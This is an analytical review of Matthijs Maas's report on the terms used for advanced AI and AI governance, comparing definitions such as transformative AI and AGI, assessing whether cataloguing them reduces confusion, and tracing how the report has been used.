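AI that mattered as much as electricity would be transformative by Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's definition, but not by Karnofsky's, which corresponds to their top level. It would also fall far short of Cotra's threshold. AI surveillance that let governments suppress dissent permanently but did nothing for growth would be at least narrowly transformative for Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone. It might meet Karnofsky's definition, depending on what "comparable" means, but it wouldn't meet Cotra's. Maas quotes definitions of the upper two levels but leaves out the lowest, which Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought existing AI might reach without further technical advances.

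Gruetzemacher and colleagues used another threshold, AI that replaces people in at least half of economically useful work. When they surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018, they avoided the term and asked what share of paid tasks AI could do. The median respondent gave even odds that AI would be able to do 50% of the tasks within 10 years and 99% within 50 years, so raising the threshold moved the forecast back by 40 years.

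Some of these definitions partly avoid Maas's objection about hindsight. Cotra's refers to what software *would* do, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's levels refer to an AI system's *potential* effects, so people can apply them in advance. But doing so requires a forecast, which a company could dispute, so the objection still seems right for regulation.

### Terms for critical capabilities

Risk-based definitions focus on particular abilities that could have extreme effects, whether or not the system is general. An "APS system" has advanced capabilities, makes and carries out plans, and understands its strategic situation. "Prepotent AI" would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has, and humanity could not stop it. Maas groups the terms into eight domains, including economic, scientific, military and political capabilities.

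Maas thinks these definitions direct attention to the points in AI development that people care about most, and that they explain the danger to the public better than a word like "AGI" does. The narrower ones are also clearer. But nobody can list every dangerous ability in advance, so a law based on a list may not cover unforeseen dangers. Regulators would also have to decide which dangers matter most, agree on tests for them and cope with many parallel terms. Maas still thinks this approach may be the most promising for regulation, but he warns that many of its terms need more work.

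AI companies have since done roughly what he suggested. Sarma and colleagues point out that the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind require stricter precautions when a model gains specific dangerous capabilities, not when it becomes generally intelligent. Lawmakers have mostly relied instead on training compute, which is easier for outsiders to check.

### Terms that fall under two headings

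Some terms appear in more than one category. "Digital people" is listed under development-based terms as a simulation of a specific person, and under risk-based terms as any digital entity with moral value and human-like skill. This is reasonable because Maas is sorting definitions, and the term has two. For "machine superintelligence", however, the same quotation appears under both form and social effects, because it describes both an intellect far beyond ours and revolutionary economic change as requirements. Listing it twice makes it easier to find but also shows that the categories overlap.

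The overlap causes more trouble when Maas reaches different conclusions about similar definitions. He puts OpenAI's definition of AGI, which is about outperforming people at valuable work, under social effects, a group whose terms people may only be able to apply in retrospect. He puts "high-level machine intelligence", which in one version means machines that do every task better and more cheaply than workers, under critical capabilities, the group he finds most promising for regulation. Yet both definitions describe what machines can do, and neither requires society to have changed, so a definition's wording is a better basis for judging it than its category.

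In the copy of the report on the Institute for Law & AI's website, Appendix 1 has about 130 definitions, more than the 101 given in the abstract, if every separately sourced quotation that defines a term is counted, including "see also" entries and repeats. There are 49 definitions for form, about 20 for routes, 15 for social effects and 48 for critical capabilities. AGI appears in two of these categories, with 20 definitions under form and three under social effects.

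The summary's count of 69 terms is close to the number of headings, about 70, but no obvious way of counting gives its total of 101 definitions. Leaving out repeats removes only one. Leaving out entries that describe events or states of the world, such as "value lock-in", still leaves more than 110, and even without the definitions of AGI the total is above 101. Maas may have added definitions after he wrote the summary. His numbered drawbacks for risk-based terms skip from three to five, which also suggests late editing. His conclusions about the terms don't depend on the total.

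### Choosing a word for an audience

Maas prefers "foundation model" and "general-purpose AI system", but otherwise he mostly judges kinds of definition and leaves the choice of word to the reader. Oliver Guest (2023) recommends specific terms in *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?*, a forum post for people who talk to officials and other non-specialists. He also recommends a draft of Maas's survey there. Guest suggests "advanced AI" as a default, provided the speaker explains what counts as advanced, and "frontier AI" for the most capable models at a given time. He recommends "general-purpose AI" and "AGI" for discussing systems that can do many tasks, although "AGI" sounds more speculative and is more closely tied to the companies building it. He advises against "transformative AI" for this audience because it is jargon, and against "superintelligence" because it sounds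 like science fiction.

Guest also considers associations that fall outside Maas's categories. "Frontier" seemed popular in Washington, at least among Democrats, but reminded one person of American colonialism. Talking about AGI might encourage more people to try to build it. These are impressions, not survey results, and some have dated quickly. An American official in 2026 would find it hard to avoid the term "super intelligence", though they would need to explain whether they meant a machine far smarter than people or AI in general.

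## Does collecting definitions make the field less confused?

The word "governance", the main subject of Part III, is a good test of Maas's method because the people who disagree about its meaning are describing their own work.

### Strategy, policy and governance

Maas sorts the vocabulary into three groups. The first contains terms for the tools people can use to influence AI, under the headings of strategy, policy and governance. The second contains terms for the field of people who study and use those tools. The third contains terms for theories of change, which connect an action now with the eventual goal it should serve.

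The definitions of the tools suggest three levels. Strategy deals with large questions, such as whether many groups or only a few should have powerful AI. Policy consists of concrete measures, from laws to voluntary standards. Governance is the widest, because it also includes social norms and what companies do internally. A licensing law would therefore be policy, while a risk committee that a company sets up unprompted would be governance.

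But many of the definitions don't keep to these levels. Among the tools, Maas lists "AI strategy research", the study of how people can best "navigate the transition" to advanced AI. It covers political, economic, military, governance and ethical dimensions. He then defines the *field* of AI governance in almost the same words, without commenting on the resemblance. Governance is still one of the dimensions in that definition, so AI governance becomes a field that studies governance, among other things.

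This is probably because the field changed its name. Carrick Flynn, who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published the definition of AI strategy research in 2017. He also quoted a draft by Allan Dafoe that made governance one of four parts of AI strategy, alongside politics, policy and the technical landscape. By the time Dafoe published *AI Governance* (2020), "governance" had become the name for the whole subject, and the phrase about navigating the transition was used to describe it. Some version of that phrase appears in five entries in Appendix 2 and in Maas's own definition.

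The appendix therefore contains less variety than its length suggests, and a note on who borrowed from whom would have helped. Aspen Digital's handbook does this for legal definitions of AI, tracing them to a few earlier ones, including one from American defence law and one from the OECD. It warns readers not to treat these as rival schools, because drafters often combine them.

### Rules, or the study of rules

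The main disagreement is over what sort of thing AI governance is. Some definitions refer to rules and institutions, while others refer to the work of making rules, research about them, or the hope that the rules will be good. The meaning of "we need more AI governance" therefore depends on which definition is used.

| AI governance as | Example from the appendix, in short | "We need more AI governance" means |
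|---|---|---|
| Rules and institutions | Norms, laws and institutions that affect what AI does to society | More rules |
| An activity | Identifying and enforcing norms for developers and AI systems | More people making and enforcing rules |
| A field of study | Research on how humanity can best manage the transition to advanced AI | More research |
| An aim | The aspiration that rules and institutions promote good decisions | Better rules, but not necessarily more of them |

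Maas lists five definitions of "AI governance" among the tools, where a reader would expect the rules themselves. Only one of the five refers simply to rules and institutions. *The longtermist AI governance landscape*, a forum post, gives the same list of norms, laws and institutions but defines governance as "bringing about" them, which makes it a job rather than a set of rules. The post also guesses that about 60 people did this job out of concern for AI's very long-term effects. Someone who read that AI governance was a tiny field might wrongly conclude that there were hardly any rules about AI.

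The names for parts of the field are no clearer. Appendix 2 defines "transformative AI governance" and "long-term AI governance" in exactly the same words, so readers can't use it to tell them apart. The shared definition covers long-term AI and any nearer-term AI or activity that could affect the long-term future. That fits "long-term AI governance" better, since AI could transform society within a few years. Maas may have copied the entry by mistake or found a source that treated the two terms as synonyms.

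"Longtermist AI governance" differs from both because it depends on motive. Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-run future is a moral priority. If two people draft the same reporting rule for AI companies, one to benefit distant generations and the other to protect today's workers, only the first is doing longtermist AI governance.

Maas had to choose between these approaches when he defined the field himself. In 2022 he called it "long-term AI governance" and defined it as the study and shaping of governance systems that affect AI in ways that "positively shape societal outcomes into the long-term future". In 2023 he renamed it "advanced AI governance". He kept the first half of the definition but removed "politics" from the list of things that make up a governance system. He changed the second half to say that these systems should help the world decide what part advanced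 AI will play in its future, and then "navigate the transition".

Maas dropped both the long-term future and the word "positively" from the definition. Dropping the long-term future opens the definition to people who care about AI for other reasons, which matches his argument that the field should include people with different motives and methods. He quotes Dafoe's advice to look for "scalable" solutions, which deal with today's problems and would also help with extreme ones later. Dropping "positively" avoids the question of which outcomes count as positive by leaving the choice to the world, which might choose not to build some systems at all. The world might also choose badly, and the new definition leaves unclear whether governance would then have failed.

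Both versions include both the study and the practice of governance, so Maas did not pick a side in the main disagreement. That is reasonable for the name of a field. "Medicine" also covers both research and treatment, and people usually know from context which one a speaker means.

### What would count as progress?

People in AI safety use the word "deconfusion" for research that makes a subject easier to think about. Nate Soares, then director of MIRI, an institute that researched the theory of AI alignment, described it in a strategy update as making people able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense" (MIRI, 2018).

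Soares's example is infinity. As a child, he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if he subtracted infinity from both sides, which seems to give 8 = 0. Georg Cantor and later mathematicians resolved the puzzle by pairing off the members of infinite collections to compare their sizes. Adding eight members to an infinite collection need not change its size, and subtracting one infinite size from another has no single answer. Soares could learn this by age 20 without being as good a mathematician as Cantor. He thinks deconfusion is valuable because one person can do the work and pass the result on.

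In 2021 the alignment researcher Adam Shimi proposed a more practical version of deconfusion, which means explaining a confusing idea through better understood ones, with an application in mind. The application can be anything, even curiosity, but it determines which version of the idea is worth having. Shimi expected the work to produce three kinds of tool. A "handle" is a definition people can use as it stands. A "language" is a set of basic concepts for building handles. A "translation" connects the confusing subject to one people already understand.

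Shimi did not count people as confused if they just hadn't read the textbook yet. Some of Maas's review helps readers of this kind. A newcomer who has never heard of "seed AI", for example, can look it up in his appendix, but this makes them better informed rather than less confused in Shimi's sense.

MIRI also refers readers to the 2017 post in which Flynn described "disentanglement research", which is work on questions so tangled and poorly defined that ordinary researchers cannot get started on them. This research succeeds if it produces questions that they can answer. Flynn thought most work on concrete AI policy had to wait for it, because a bad law is hard to reverse.

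One reader objected that AI strategy depends on governments and companies, and that ten clever people theorising about such organisations would mostly produce ideas that an experienced insider could refute in minutes. The post is now marked as no longer endorsed. The claim that policy had to wait now looks weak, because lawmakers in the EU and California didn't wait for researchers to agree on terminology. But Flynn's test for good conceptual work doesn't depend on that claim.

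Maas writes of "disentangling" terms and bringing "clarity", which is closer to Flynn's vocabulary than "deconfusion", a word he doesn't use in the body of the report. In the companion report, he again aims to disentangle the field.

### How the report measures up

By Soares's standard, Maas's review does fairly well at making a careful reader less confused. Anyone who has seen the definitions of governance side by side is less likely to switch meanings partway through an argument. But Cantor made infinity less confusing by introducing a better concept, not by collecting what people had meant by it. Maas rarely tries to improve on the concepts he collects.

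By Shimi's standard, the report is stronger on AI than on governance. Maas names three purposes for defining terms such as AGI and judges each kind of definition by how well it serves them. That gives him an application, and his four categories give readers a language for comparing terms. In Part III, on governance, he lists no benefits or drawbacks and does not ask which definition suits which purpose. He could have, because a foundation deciding which grants count as AI governance needs to know whether research qualifies, while a company that promises "good AI governance" needs a list of internal practices.

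Maas builds a more precise language in Appendix 3, where he gives nine terms one definition each. Several of them together describe how people influence decisions. Suppose a university researcher drafts a bill to license the most capable AI models. The draft is a "policy product", one type of "asset". The researcher gives evidence to a committee, which is a "pathway", a way for outsiders to influence the people who decide. The legislature is a "key actor", licensing is its "lever", and the vote is a "key decision" if it has a large effect that would be hard to undo. With these terms, two people who disagree about the researcher's plan can say where they think it will fail. One may doubt that the committee has any influence, while the other may doubt that licensing would make AI safer.

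The last of the nine terms, "beneficial AI outcomes", is the weakest. Maas defines it as outcomes that are "desired and/or non-catastrophic", but a world can avoid catastrophe and still be one few people want. He admits the concept needs much more work. Every plan described in this vocabulary should serve such outcomes, so two people could agree on every step of a plan and still want different results.

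### Does everyone need to agree?

Maas could fairly reply that he set out to explain disagreements over words, not to end them. He made a similar argument about plans in 2022, distinguishing three things the field might need.

- Strategic clarity means having a well-grounded account of the problem that leads to a clear plan.
- Strategic consensus means that almost everyone shares the same plan.
- Strategic coherence means that different groups' plans do not disastrously interfere with each other.

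Maas thought the field needed at least one clear account. He was less sure it needed consensus, since several clear but different plans might be acceptable, or even better, if they were coherent.

The distinction also applies to words. Two researchers can use "AI governance" differently without harm if each says what they mean, but everyone bound by a statute has to work from the same definition. Jurisdictions are somewhere in between. The EU and California can use different thresholds as long as a company can obey both, although New York chose to adopt California's wording. So Maas's reply is convincing for research but weaker for regulation, where he thought wording mattered most.

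Glossaries take the opposite approach and choose one meaning for each term. The current version of IAPP's *Key terms for AI governance* (2023) has 99 entries, including "AI governance", "artificial general intelligence" and everyday terms such as "chatbot". *EU-US Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*, published by the American standards agency NIST, lists 65 terms that experts drew from key EU and American documents to create a shared understanding for transatlantic cooperation. The experts called this first list preliminary.

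A glossary is more useful than Maas's catalogue to someone who has to act. A compliance officer writing a company policy needs one definition of "AI governance", and Maas gives eight. Negotiators who have agreed on a list of definitions can also spend their time on the substance. But a glossary that gives one definition per term leaves out the alternatives. A reader who learns one meaning of "AGI" from it may not know that OpenAI's charter uses another, and may think that two people disagree about the facts when they only disagree about the word. Maas's catalogue is better for spotting that mistake, and for drafting a glossary in the first place.

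### Who has used it?

There is little evidence that Maas's report has changed how people talk. Sun and colleagues cite it as a comprehensive overview, and Guest recommended a draft, but neither shows that other people changed their terms because of it. Maas announced it on the EA Forum on 28 November 2023, along with two other reports in the series. More than two years later, the post had 32 points and no comments. His post on international AI institutions two months earlier had received 53 points. Forum votes are a poor measure of a legal report's readership, but the EA Forum serves the community whose vocabulary he was trying to clarify.

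The clearest case of adoption is *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, a post about preparing for several possible futures at once. It takes the term "strategic parameters", one of the nine terms in Appendix 3, from Maas's report and quotes his definition. The term means features of the world that determine which actions make sense, such as how soon advanced AI will arrive and how many groups are building it. One example is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that people find a single usable definition easier to adopt than a list of rival ones.

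Some teaching material on AI governance also credits Maas for its definition of the field, but cites his 2022 work. That definition keeps the words "politics" and "positively", which he later removed, and leaves out the long-term future, as he did.

New terms have also kept appearing, such as "Broadly Capable AI" in a 2024 paper. *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, compares nine "strategic visions", which closely resemble what Maas had called strategic perspectives. This adds another term, but the comparison produces a useful result. Better cybersecurity at AI companies is desirable under almost all nine visions, while increasing America's lead over China looks less valuable under those meant to preserve an international balance of power. This is close to what Flynn wanted from disentanglement, and to what Maas set out to do in 2022.

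In August 2024, ten months after Maas's report, one stated goal of *The AI regulator's toolbox* was still to align the field's use of terms so that even experienced researchers could understand each other. The confusion might have been worse without Maas's report, so this doesn't show that he failed. A fairer test, which nobody seems to have tried, would be to ask researchers to explain a passage about "AI governance" before and after reading his definitions and see whether they misunderstood each other less often.
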